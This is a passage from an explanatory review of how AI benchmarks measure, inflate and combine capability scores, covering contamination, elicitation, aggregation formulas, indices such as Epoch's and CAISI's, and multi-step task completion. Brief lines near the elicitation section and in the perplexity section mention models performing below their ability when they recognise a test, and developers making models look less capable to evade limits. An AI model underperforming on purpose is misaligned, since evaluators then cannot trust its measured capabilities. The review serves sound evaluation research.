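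Nearly every benchmark in the review had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested or covered concepts with no clear definition. About 61% treated the concept as a combination of several abilities. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. A benchmark can still be good even if its paper omits that evidence, so these figures are better evidence of how little users know about their tests than of how often scores are wrong. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released on their own.

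Tests most often miss their target by demanding other abilities as well. Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to check 20 benchmarks for this problem. If a benchmark claims to measure logic, they expect its items to cover a wide range of logical demand and to require little of any other ability. None of the 20 met both criteria. MedCalcBench, for example, claims to test medical calculation, but its items varied most usefully in how much attention they demand, because the model has to find the right figures in a patient's notes. A model that can recall every formula could therefore get a low score by overlooking figures.

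Scores also fall when a test demands things other than the skill it measures. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require answers in a particular structure, such as a computer data format, which can be difficult in itself. Putting a lot of work into one item, such as ten sums in a row, also lowers the score without requiring greater skill.

Multiple-choice questions inflate scores because models can guess. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it will score 60% + 40% × ¼ = 70% on average. A biased selection of questions can also inflate scores. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high AIME score would not predict success on problems with harder numbers.

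In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used correlations to test whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after quality checks. For knowledge and reasoning, benchmarks of the same concept often did not rank the models more similarly.

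They also analyzed individual answers, using a version of the logistic model in which every item has the same slope. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions from one shared ability with predictions from a separate ability for each benchmark. Separate abilities improved AUROC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. On this evidence, reasoning benchmarks have no more in common with each other than with knowledge benchmarks.

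This does not mean that knowledge and reasoning are the same. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which makes scores on most tests rise together. Zhou and colleagues' ratings can separate the two skills because the ratings depend on what the items require, not on which models take the test.

The format of a test also affected the results. When Desai and colleagues used both concept and format to predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models, format had about twice the effect of concept. Benchmarks with free-text answers marked by another AI model formed a group of their own, whatever they were meant to measure.

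The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores seemed to measure reasoning instead. One of its questions asks whether a man or a woman at a gym is strong, when the text gives no clue. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, so a developer could raise it by improving the model's reasoning without making the model any less prejudiced.

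Bean and colleagues recommend testing the side skills separately. If a planning test requires answers in a data format, evaluators can first check whether the model can produce that format on a task that needs no planning, or let it try again after a formatting error. In a test of mathematical reasoning, they can accept a formula and have a computer do the arithmetic. Evaluators can also use demand levels to choose items that require a lot of planning and little else, though such items are rare in existing benchmarks.

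### Training on the test

The presence of test items in a model's training data, known as *contamination*, inflates its scores.

Suppose the billing model, with its planning ability of 3.2, has memorised the answers to 40% of the hard test. It gets those right and solves 30% of the rest, so its score is 40% + 60% × 30% = 58%. An evaluator who fits the logistic model to that result would put its ability at just over 4. However, memorisation can be visible in the success rates at different levels. If the memorised items are spread evenly across the levels, success rises only from 86% to 91% at level 2, but from 23% to 54% at level 4. The curve becomes flatter because the billing model now answers many hard items from memory.

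Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes many published tests. About four in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused material from older benchmarks or human exams. Researchers can also leak test items when they test models on them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 255 studies, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to OpenAI's models in one year.

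These figures show how often contamination could occur but not how much it raises scores. Zhou and colleagues' atypicality ratings are also indirect, because they are GPT-4o's judgements of how likely an item is to have appeared elsewhere, and nobody searched the training data. GPT-4o correctly answered 98.3% of the items from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The researchers attribute this to how familiar such questions are, but the questions may simply have been easy for it.

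A more direct method is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score drops. Bean and colleagues report that researchers have done this for GSM8K and found significant drops, which probably indicate contamination. They advise benchmark designers to keep some items secret, or to generate new ones by computer for each test. Designers can also add a unique string of characters to the published files so that developers can find and remove the test from their training data.

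### Tuning to a known test

Developers can also inflate a score without the model seeing the answers. When a benchmark becomes popular, they try many training methods and keep the ones that raise the score. Bean and colleagues explain that the retained methods gradually become specialised for that test.

Part of the apparent gain may be luck. If a team trains 20 versions of a model, each with a 70% chance of solving any item, and tries them all on a 200-item test, the scores will vary by chance and the best will average about 76%. If the team publishes that version's score, it will report a six-point improvement that should disappear on a new test.

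The rest of the gain may be real but narrow. A model might get better at planning in puzzles like the benchmark's but no better at planning a release schedule. Reusing test material makes this harder to notice, because a model tuned to an old benchmark may also do well on a new one that shares many of its items. Bean and colleagues describe this mechanism but don't estimate its size. It is difficult to measure because outsiders seldom know how many versions a developer tried.

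A secret test helps only if developers can't get scores on it often, because each published result gives them another chance to pick the version that scores best. A company buying a model can avoid this problem by writing 200 planning problems from its own records and never publishing them, since no developer could have tuned a model to them. But with 200 items, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a three-point lead is too small to justify choosing one model over another.

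### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. Too little of it produces a score below what the model can do. For example, evaluators may use a poor prompt, switch off the model's reasoning, withhold a tool such as a calculator, or cut off the answer too soon.

From more than 112,000 records, Gringras and Salahshoor selected 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among full-text papers about reasoning models, only 21% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Readers of the rest can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or the settings. An estimated 52% of abstracts described their findings as being about "AI" in general rather than the models they tested.

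Many papers also tested old or cheap models. The median paper's models were 10.5 points behind the best available one on Epoch AI's capability index, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers did not give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.5 points. The estimated dates may explain part of this difference, but researchers who report dates may also choose their models more carefully. An old model's score can be accurate for that model, but it is a mistake to apply it to a newer one.

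Small losses from poor settings could compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine separate choices each preserved 95% of a model's performance, 0.95⁹, or 63%, would remain. At 90% each, only 39% would remain. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they assume that the losses are independent, but a model with more time to reason may partly make up for the lack of a tool.

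Even careful studies can underestimate a model in this way. Zhou and colleagues ran o1 at its "low" reasoning setting, so its abilities may have been higher than their curves indicate. Because they reported the setting, readers can allow for it. Carro and colleagues list the conditions that every evaluation should state, including how the evaluators accessed and configured the model, any additional tools, and the limit on its output length or number of queries. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for the same purpose and want journals to enforce it.

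More elicitation isn't always better for a buyer. If the billing model solves a level 4 item 23% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 93% chance of solving the item at least once in ten attempts. That matters to an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities, since one success may be enough to cause harm. The company benefits from the extra attempts only if someone or something can recognise a correct plan among the ten. Otherwise, 23% is the better estimate of how often the model will succeed in practice.

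Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which could raise a score if they take more care or lower it if they perform below their ability. Evaluators can reduce the risk of a misleading score by using realistic test conditions and comparing the results with records of ordinary use.

Several of these errors can affect the same comparison. Suppose two models both have a planning ability of 3.2 and should score 30% on the hard test. One has memorised 40% of the items and gets 58%. Evaluators test the other with reasoning off, and it gets 20%. The company sees a gap of 38 points between two equally good planners, and testing more items in the same way would only make it more confident in the wrong choice. To find that the models are equal, it would have to test both on new items under the same settings, with reasoning on.

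## Formulas for combining component scores

Suppose the insurance company has accurate scores for knowledge, coding and planning from two new models. Model A scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30, and Model B scores 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65. The company can't say which is better overall until it chooses an aggregation rule. Most of the usual rules are versions of one formula, the *power mean*:

M = (Σ w x^ρ)^(1/ρ)

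Each x is a component score, each w is its weight, and Σ means the sum over all components. The weights add up to 1. The exponent ρ (rho) controls how much a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. When ρ is 1, the formula gives the weighted average. As ρ approaches 0, the result approaches the *geometric mean*, which for three equally weighted scores is the cube root of their product. When ρ is very negative, the result is close to the lowest score.

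| Rule | ρ | Model A | Model B | Points of coding that one point of planning is worth to Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | near 0 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 3 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 9 |
| Minimum | very negative | 0.30 | 0.65 | No amount of coding helps |

Model A scores higher than Model B under the average but lower under the other three rules. The ranking reverses when ρ is about 0.76, which is close to the plain average, so the company can prefer Model B without believing in a strict bottleneck.

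The last column shows how each rule trades off one component against another. With equal weights, a small gain in planning raises the combined score (coding score ÷ planning score)^(1 − ρ) times as much as the same gain in coding. Model A's coding score is three times its planning score, so its ratio is 3^(1 − ρ).

With the average, a one-point gain in coding always makes up for a one-point loss in planning, even in a model that can hardly plan. This is reasonable if the scores measure separate kinds of work. The geometric mean depends on percentage changes, so a one-point gain counts for more when the component's score is low. It also ranks models in the same order as the product of their scores, which is the natural forecast for a chain of independent steps. The minimum allows no substitution, like the ATLAS rule that multiplied a division's score by the lower of two percentages. A power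 mean with an exponent above 1 favors the strongest component, which might suit a laboratory that needs one outstanding ability and has staff who can do the rest.

Different component profiles can also produce the same composite score. A model that scores 0.70 on every component has the same average as Model A, and Reynolds warns that a later decision may depend on the differences that an average removes.

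### Compensation in the AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* adds up its domain scores, so its ρ is 1. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth. A system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories would score 90 out of 100.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to this kind of trade. A system that scores 90% on speed earns 9 points towards general intelligence even if it forgets everything between sessions. Reynolds doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent, and adds that many models forget in this way and rely on long inputs or external storage to compensate.

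Changing the weights would not remove the problem. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall only from 57 to 51. Weights set how much each component matters on average, but the effect of a very weak component depends on ρ.

High scores can also compensate for low ones within a domain. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning. It got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's mental states, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Fourati (2025) calculates in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a weighted geometric mean would reduce the 70% to 19%.

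Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes a stricter overall score, which is the average of the power means for all exponents from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score falls from 58% under the plain average (one point above the published score) to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

These totals depend heavily on how the formula treats zero. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. With Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, this gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would give about 39%, and would raise the overall result from 24% to about 36%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a score of 0.0001% from a score of 1%, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Much of the drop from 58% to 24% comes from that choice.

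Part of the case for a stricter rule comes from research on people. Fourati cites evidence that weak working memory can limit reasoning, which suggests a bottleneck. People who are good at one ability also tend to be good at others, but this is weaker support because abilities can rise together without any of them limiting the rest.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to the plain average of 58%. But GPT-5 would have scored higher on an easier set of puzzles, and that score might have matched the plain average.

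One practical argument for letting strong components partly compensate for weak ones is that GPT-5 was useful for many jobs although it stored nothing. A rule that gives it almost no credit scores it about the same as a much worse model with the same gap. Fourati accepts that the strictest versions are too harsh and recommends publishing the plain average as well.

### The AAI-Index

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, builds the geometric mean into an index from the start. The AAI-Index covers ten components, including planning, memory, tool use, coordination with other agents, and the amount of work done per dollar. Self-revision, the ability of a system to improve itself without human help, has a weight of 1.5. Physical action has a weight of 0.5 and the other eight have a weight of 1, for a total of 10. The index is

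(x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/10)

Doubling any component with a weight of 1 multiplies the index by 2^0.1, a gain of about 7%, whether the component rises from 0.40 to 0.80 or from 0.01 to 0.02. This encourages developers to work on weaknesses, as Chojecki intends, but it also means a tiny measurement error in a very weak component can change the index as much as a large improvement in a strong one.

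A zero in any component makes the whole index zero. Chojecki's scale puts fixed scripts at level 0 and simple language-model agents at level 1. Both score zero for self-revision, so both have an index of zero, although the agents can do far more. Software that doesn't control a robot would also have an index of zero, because it scores zero for physical action, so Chojecki sets the weight of that component to zero for software.

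A component's zero point depends on the choice of baseline. Chojecki converts each raw result with the formula (result − baseline) ÷ (target − baseline), and sets anything below the baseline to zero. Suppose a system solves 60% of planning tasks and the target is 90%. Its planning score is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, if the baseline is 50%, but if the baseline is 60%, both its planning score and its index are zero. Chojecki suggests using a well-tuned language-model agent as the baseline, so a system that does no better than this agent on one component could get an index of zero, whatever its scores on the other nine.

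A system's level depends on separate minimums as well as the index. To count as full AGI, for example, a system must reach minimums such as 0.90 for planning and 0.85 for memory. These minimums are easier to interpret than the index, because a system that meets them has shown a stated amount of each ability. The experiments with the scale use synthetic data, so they do not test whether the index or the levels predict useful work.

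### Why percentages are hard to combine

The baseline problem is one example of the general difficulty of putting different component scores on a common scale. Adding 10 points to every system's planning score can change the ranking by geometric mean but not the ranking by plain average. Doubling every planning score can change the ranking by average but not the ranking by geometric mean. Evaluators who use either formula therefore have to justify their choice of scale as well as the formula.

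Changing the difficulty of the test can affect both. On the original planning test, Model A scored 0.30 and Model B scored 0.65. Under the logistic model, easier items might raise these scores to 0.60 and 0.87. Model A would then lead by 0.80 to 0.76 on the average and by 0.79 to 0.75 on the geometric mean. Model B had the higher geometric mean on the harder test, so that ranking would reverse without any change in either model.

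Scores on different tests are therefore not comparable just because they are all percentages. A score of 60% on a hard planning test may represent a rarer ability than 90% on an easy coding test. Military analysts faced the same problem with mortars and tanks, and mostly solved it by asking officers to rate the value of one relative to the other. AI evaluators can instead estimate each test's difficulty from the results, because many models have been run on several of the same tests.

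### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues do this with the logistic curve that psychologists use for single test items, but put a whole benchmark in the place of an item:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. All three are unknown in advance and are estimated together from the scores. An invented example with all slopes equal to 1 shows how this works.

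| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Model 2 | Not tested | 50% |
| Model 3 | 88% | Not tested |

Model 1 scored 73% on Benchmark X, which puts its capability one unit above X's difficulty, and 27% on Benchmark Y, which puts it one unit below Y's. So Y is two units harder than X. Model 2 scored 50% on Y, so its capability equals Y's difficulty and is two units above X's. Model 3 scored 88% on X, which also puts it two units above X's difficulty. Models 2 and 3 therefore come out equal. They never took the same benchmark, but they can be compared because Model 1 took both.

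Real scores never fit this neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those provide few links between benchmarks. They then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

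The scale needs a fixed starting point and a fixed unit, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the public Epoch Capabilities Index uses different units, in which GPT-5 is fixed at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful on this scale, because its zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 20% more capable than one at 125.

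This method makes the scores comparable, but the index is still compensatory, so a model that is better than expected at coding and worse than expected at images can get the same index score as a model with no such imbalance.

The method also weights benchmarks in a way that nobody chose. The logistic curve is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. If two benchmarks have equal slopes, a score one point off the prediction counts about 13 times as much when the predicted score is 50% as when it is 98%. As models improve, the index depends less on older tests and more on newer, harder ones, so a five-point rise may not reflect the same gain in capability every year.

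The estimates also move when Epoch AI adds data. It put Gemini 3 Flash at 152.87 in a table that runs to December 2025 and at 150.71 in a later one. The uncertainty is larger than many of the gaps between leading models. In the first table, Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 159.4) and GPT-5.2 has 152.0 (148.8 to 157.2). These intervals overlap heavily, so a buyer can't be sure that Gemini 3 Pro is really ahead.

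Some evidence supports combining benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the *time horizon*, the research group METR's measure of how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Part of the agreement arises because newer models do better on both measures, but this is also true of the single benchmarks. The comparison supports using the combined score to track broad trends in software and similar work, but it doesn't show that the score is a reliable way to choose a model for a specific use, such as one company's billing system.

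### Which tests go into the score

The same method can give quite different results with different tests. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In DeepSeek's own results, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

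CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains for the main comparison.

| Domain | Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 90% |
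| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 94% | 96% |

On CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek's model averages 41% and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 56%. On the other six benchmarks, DeepSeek's model is slightly ahead, by 87.8% to 87.2%. An evaluator could therefore report either a tie or a clear gap using only correct scores, depending on which tests they include.

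CAISI reduced this risk by committing to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also used ARC-AGI-2 items that are not public and kept PortBench private, a test that asks a model to translate command-line programs from one programming language to another. Developers could not easily have trained on these two tests, so contamination or tuning may explain part of the difference between the public and private results. They probably don't explain all of it, because DeepSeek's model also did much worse on the security test, which CAISI does not list among its held-out benchmarks. The model may be weaker at security, program translation and unfamiliar puzzles than at mathematics.

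CAISI combined the results using a version of the logistic model with the same slope for every task. It gave the five domains equal weight and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Unless the formula corrects for it, splitting a component into more tests gives that component more weight. Mathematics has three benchmarks and computer security has one, so in a simple average of all nine percentages, mathematics would count for a third of the total and security for a ninth. Claude Opus 4.6 would lead by 4.8 points in that average. Equal weights for the domains raise the lead to 7.7 points.

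On CAISI's final scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek's model has 800, so Claude Opus 4.6 should solve about three in four tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The eight-month estimate is close to the average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023 that Epoch found with its own index. But the estimate depends on equal weights, which suit a government as interested in security and science as in software. A company that needs only the kind of mathematics in these competitions would find no lag.

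The score also omits price. CAISI calculated costs separately and found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks.

### Weights set by the job

Epoch and CAISI give every buyer the same combined score, whereas Prunty and colleagues weight the components according to the job. Their method uses two combining rules.

They need one rule to work out a system's profile, because most test items require several abilities at once. For each ability that an item requires, they subtract the demand level from the system's capability to get a margin, m. They then combine the margins with a *soft minimum*:

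z = α − (1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τm))

The chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and α is a constant that all the systems share. The number τ (tau) has a similar role to ρ. Suppose an item requires three abilities, the system's margins are +3, +3 and −1, and α is 0. If τ is close to 0, the formula averages the margins and predicts an 84% chance of success. If τ is very large, only the worst margin counts and the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues set τ to 1, which gives 52%, so the weak ability lowers the chance a great deal but the strong ones still help.

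They chose τ = 1 using 20 simulated systems whose true abilities they knew. The lowest correlation between true and estimated values for any ability was 0.61 with τ at 0, 0.76 with τ at 1, and 0.72 with τ at 2. Setting τ to 1 therefore makes profiles easier to estimate from this set of tests.

In this method, a system's score for a job is a weighted geometric mean, which is the weighted power mean with ρ at 0. The weights come from the points that employees gave each ability in the questionnaires, and users can sharpen them by raising them to a power. If employees gave three abilities 50, 30 and 20 points, the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%. Squaring the points first changes the weights to about 66%, 24% and 11%.

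Prunty and colleagues report capabilities on a logarithmic scale, which makes the geometric mean less strict than it sounds. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the arithmetic mean of the logarithms, so the job score on that scale is a weighted average. One unit of knowledge can therefore replace one unit of planning if their weights are equal. The same rule can be strict on one scale and fully compensatory on another, so readers need to know the scale to interpret the rule.

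This affects what a buyer can conclude. Suppose the billing job has weights of 50% for knowledge, 30% for coding and 20% for planning. On the logarithmic scale, one system has capabilities of 6 in knowledge, 5 in coding and 1 in planning, and another has 4, 4 and 3.

| | Knowledge (50%) | Coding (30%) | Planning (20%) | Job score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4.7 |
| System 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
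| Level the job requires | 3 | 3 | 2 | |

System 1 scores higher but falls short of the planning level the job requires, while System 2 meets all three requirements. The weights don't reflect this because employees said how important each ability was, not how much of it the work demands. A job can require a certain level of an ability even if that ability is of minor importance overall. Prunty and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their job requirements.

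Employees rarely chose object permanence, perhaps because people use it without noticing. If nobody chooses an ability, its weight is zero, so a system's weakness in it can't lower the score under any value of ρ. Even the minimum includes only abilities with a positive weight.

The job weights made little difference to which system came first. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score for all 18 kinds of work, from coding to building rapport. Employees gave most of the weight to planning, language and three kinds of memory in nearly every activity, so the weighted scores were similar across activities. Most of these employers might have chosen the same system using a general index. The weights are more useful for deciding which work to hand over to AI, and more specific weights for a single duty might distinguish the systems better.

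The insurance company could sensibly set minimum levels for the abilities the job requires, remove any system that falls below them, and use weights to rank the rest. Chojecki's levels combine minimums with an index in this way. The company would need demand ratings for its own tasks to know where to set the minimums.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Every index so far requires someone to choose components and weights. A single measurement that draws on many abilities, such as *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, might seem to avoid this. If AI companies agreed to limit their models' capabilities, and to raise the limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, they could define each limit as a level of perplexity.

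To calculate perplexity, evaluators show the model a text and record the probability it assigns to each successive word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is then equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words.

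Text prediction is an attractive measure because almost any knowledge or skill can help a model predict some text. A model that understands chemistry should be better at guessing the next word in a chemistry paper. Evaluators also don't have to find new questions each time models master the old ones.

The choice of text still determines the components and their weights. If 2% of the words come from legal documents, law has a weight of 2%, and a model can make up for poor predictions there with slightly better ones elsewhere. Different models also divide text into pieces of different sizes, so evaluators have to convert the results to a common unit, such as a character, before they compare them.

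Companies could also game such a limit by making a model look less capable than it is, the opposite of what developers try to do on an ordinary leaderboard. For example, they could train it in a way that worsens its predictions of ordinary text but leaves its other abilities intact.

A limit on perplexity might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. This can make a model much better at coding or planning without making it better at predicting text, so a company close to the limit could keep making its models more capable while their perplexity stayed the same.

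## Tasks made of several steps

When a job has several steps, the average of the step scores can be far from the chance of finishing the job. Suppose the billing job has five steps: reading the complaint, finding the fault, writing a repair, testing it and releasing it. A model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first four steps but only 20% of the time at the release. Its average score is 76%, but if every step must succeed and failures are independent, its chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 13%.

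| Model | First four steps | Release | Average | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 13% |
| Better at the first four steps | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 19% |
| Better at the release | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 39% |

The two improved models have almost the same average score, but one finishes twice as many jobs as the other. Unless the release improves, even perfect scores on the other four steps would raise the chance of finishing to only 20%. Raising any step's score by one point raises the chance of finishing by the product of the other four scores, which is 0.66 points for the release and 0.15 points for each other step.

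Economists know this pattern from Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of the work on each task to get the value of the finished product. Suppose two workers have a quality of 0.9, two have a quality of 0.5, and each firm needs two people. Pairing the good workers with each other gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A good worker is therefore worth most to a firm whose other workers are also good.

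The same is true of an upgrade to an AI model. Raising the repair score from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 1.3 percentage points to the chance of finishing if the release works 20% of the time, and 5.9 points if it works 90% of the time. One company could therefore gain over four times as much as another from the same upgrade.

Kremer assumes that several mediocre workers can't replace one good one. This is often wrong for AI, since a company can run the same model ten times and keep the best result.

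### Corrections to simple multiplication

Simple multiplication leaves out several things, including retries. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the original example, where the chance of finishing was 13%.

| Change to the example | Usual direction | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| The repair step works only 70% of the time when the model starts from its own diagnosis | Down | 10% |
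| Failures at the first four steps happen only on jobs where the release would fail too | Up | 20% |
| The model gets three independent attempts at the release | Up | 32% |
| Testing catches half the bad repairs, and a second repair works 90% of the time | Up | 14% |
| There is a second, independent way to release that works half the time | Up | 39% |

The first row concerns *conditional probability*. The chance of finishing a chain is the chance that the first step succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Separate tests don't measure these conditional chances, because evaluators usually start each test from a clean input. In real work, the model has to write its repair from its own diagnosis, which may be correct but vague, and this can make the repair less likely to succeed than its separate test suggests. The repair can also be more likely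 to succeed, since a model that has just found the fault may already understand the code around it.

Early language models often failed to combine steps they could do separately. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 questions that combined two facts, such as who won a golf tournament in the year a certain singer was born. When GPT-3 could answer both parts separately, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, and this rate was no lower for larger versions. It made this mistake less often when it first wrote out the intermediate questions and answered them. Reasoning models now work in much the same way, so the 40% figure is out of date.

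*Correlated failures* usually raise the chance of finishing. An obscure program may make every step harder, so the failures are concentrated in the same few jobs and more of the others get finished. Step scores alone therefore don't determine the completion rate. For the model that releases successfully 60% of the time, multiplication gives 39%. The true rate could be as low as 20%, if no job would fail at more than one step, or as high as 60%, if every job that fails early would also have failed at the release.

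The same clustering makes retries less useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin flip, only 3% of tasks would give the same result six times, and 98% would have at least one success. In fact, retries could have solved at most about two-thirds of the tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a broader analysis of METR's data, in which every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

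Retries also help only with steps that the model can repeat. It can rewrite a repair repeatedly, but it can't take back wrong invoices that customers have already received.

Error recovery within a run raises the estimate if the model fixes more than it spoils. Suppose a model reviews 100 of its own repairs, of which 90 are right. If it fixes five of the ten bad ones but spoils nine of the good ones, it ends up with 86 good repairs. An evaluator who counted only the five fixes would conclude that the review helped. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators record both the errors a system fixes and the correct answers it spoils.

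If there are several ways to complete a step, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

In the last row of the table, the model's own release works 20% of the time and an alternative works 50% of the time. At least one works 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time, so adding the backup helps the company as much as tripling the model's own success rate would.

Military analysts use the same two rules. In *Complex Electromagnetic Space Combat System-of-systems Modeling and Key Node Identification Method*, Liu, Han and Peng (2025) model a fleet as a network in which a sensor finds a target, a commander gives an order and a third unit jams the enemy's electronics. They multiply the scores of the links in each such cycle, penalize long cycles, and combine the cycles with the formula for alternatives. When they remove one unit at a time from their invented battle, losing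 the cruiser reduces the fleet's score by 31%, while losing any one fighter reduces it by less than 0.1%. A sum of weapon scores would not reveal this, because it ignores which units the others depend on.

The formula for alternatives assumes the routes fail independently, which is doubtful when they share a unit. Suppose two routes both pass through a command aircraft that works half the time, and the rest of each route works 90% of the time. Each route succeeds 45% of the time, and the formula gives 1 − 0.55² = 70% for the pair. But neither route works without the aircraft, so the true figure is just under 50%. The billing company would make the same mistake if it counted two models as independent backups when both rely on the same faulty documentation.

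### Errors in long chains

Small differences in accuracy per step have large effects on long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any error ruins the task, the chance of finishing falls to 50% after about ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*) steps. This is 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. The model's score on a test of single steps would rise by only 0.9 percentage points, but it could complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem slower than it is.

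They also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. When they answered without reasoning beforehand, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

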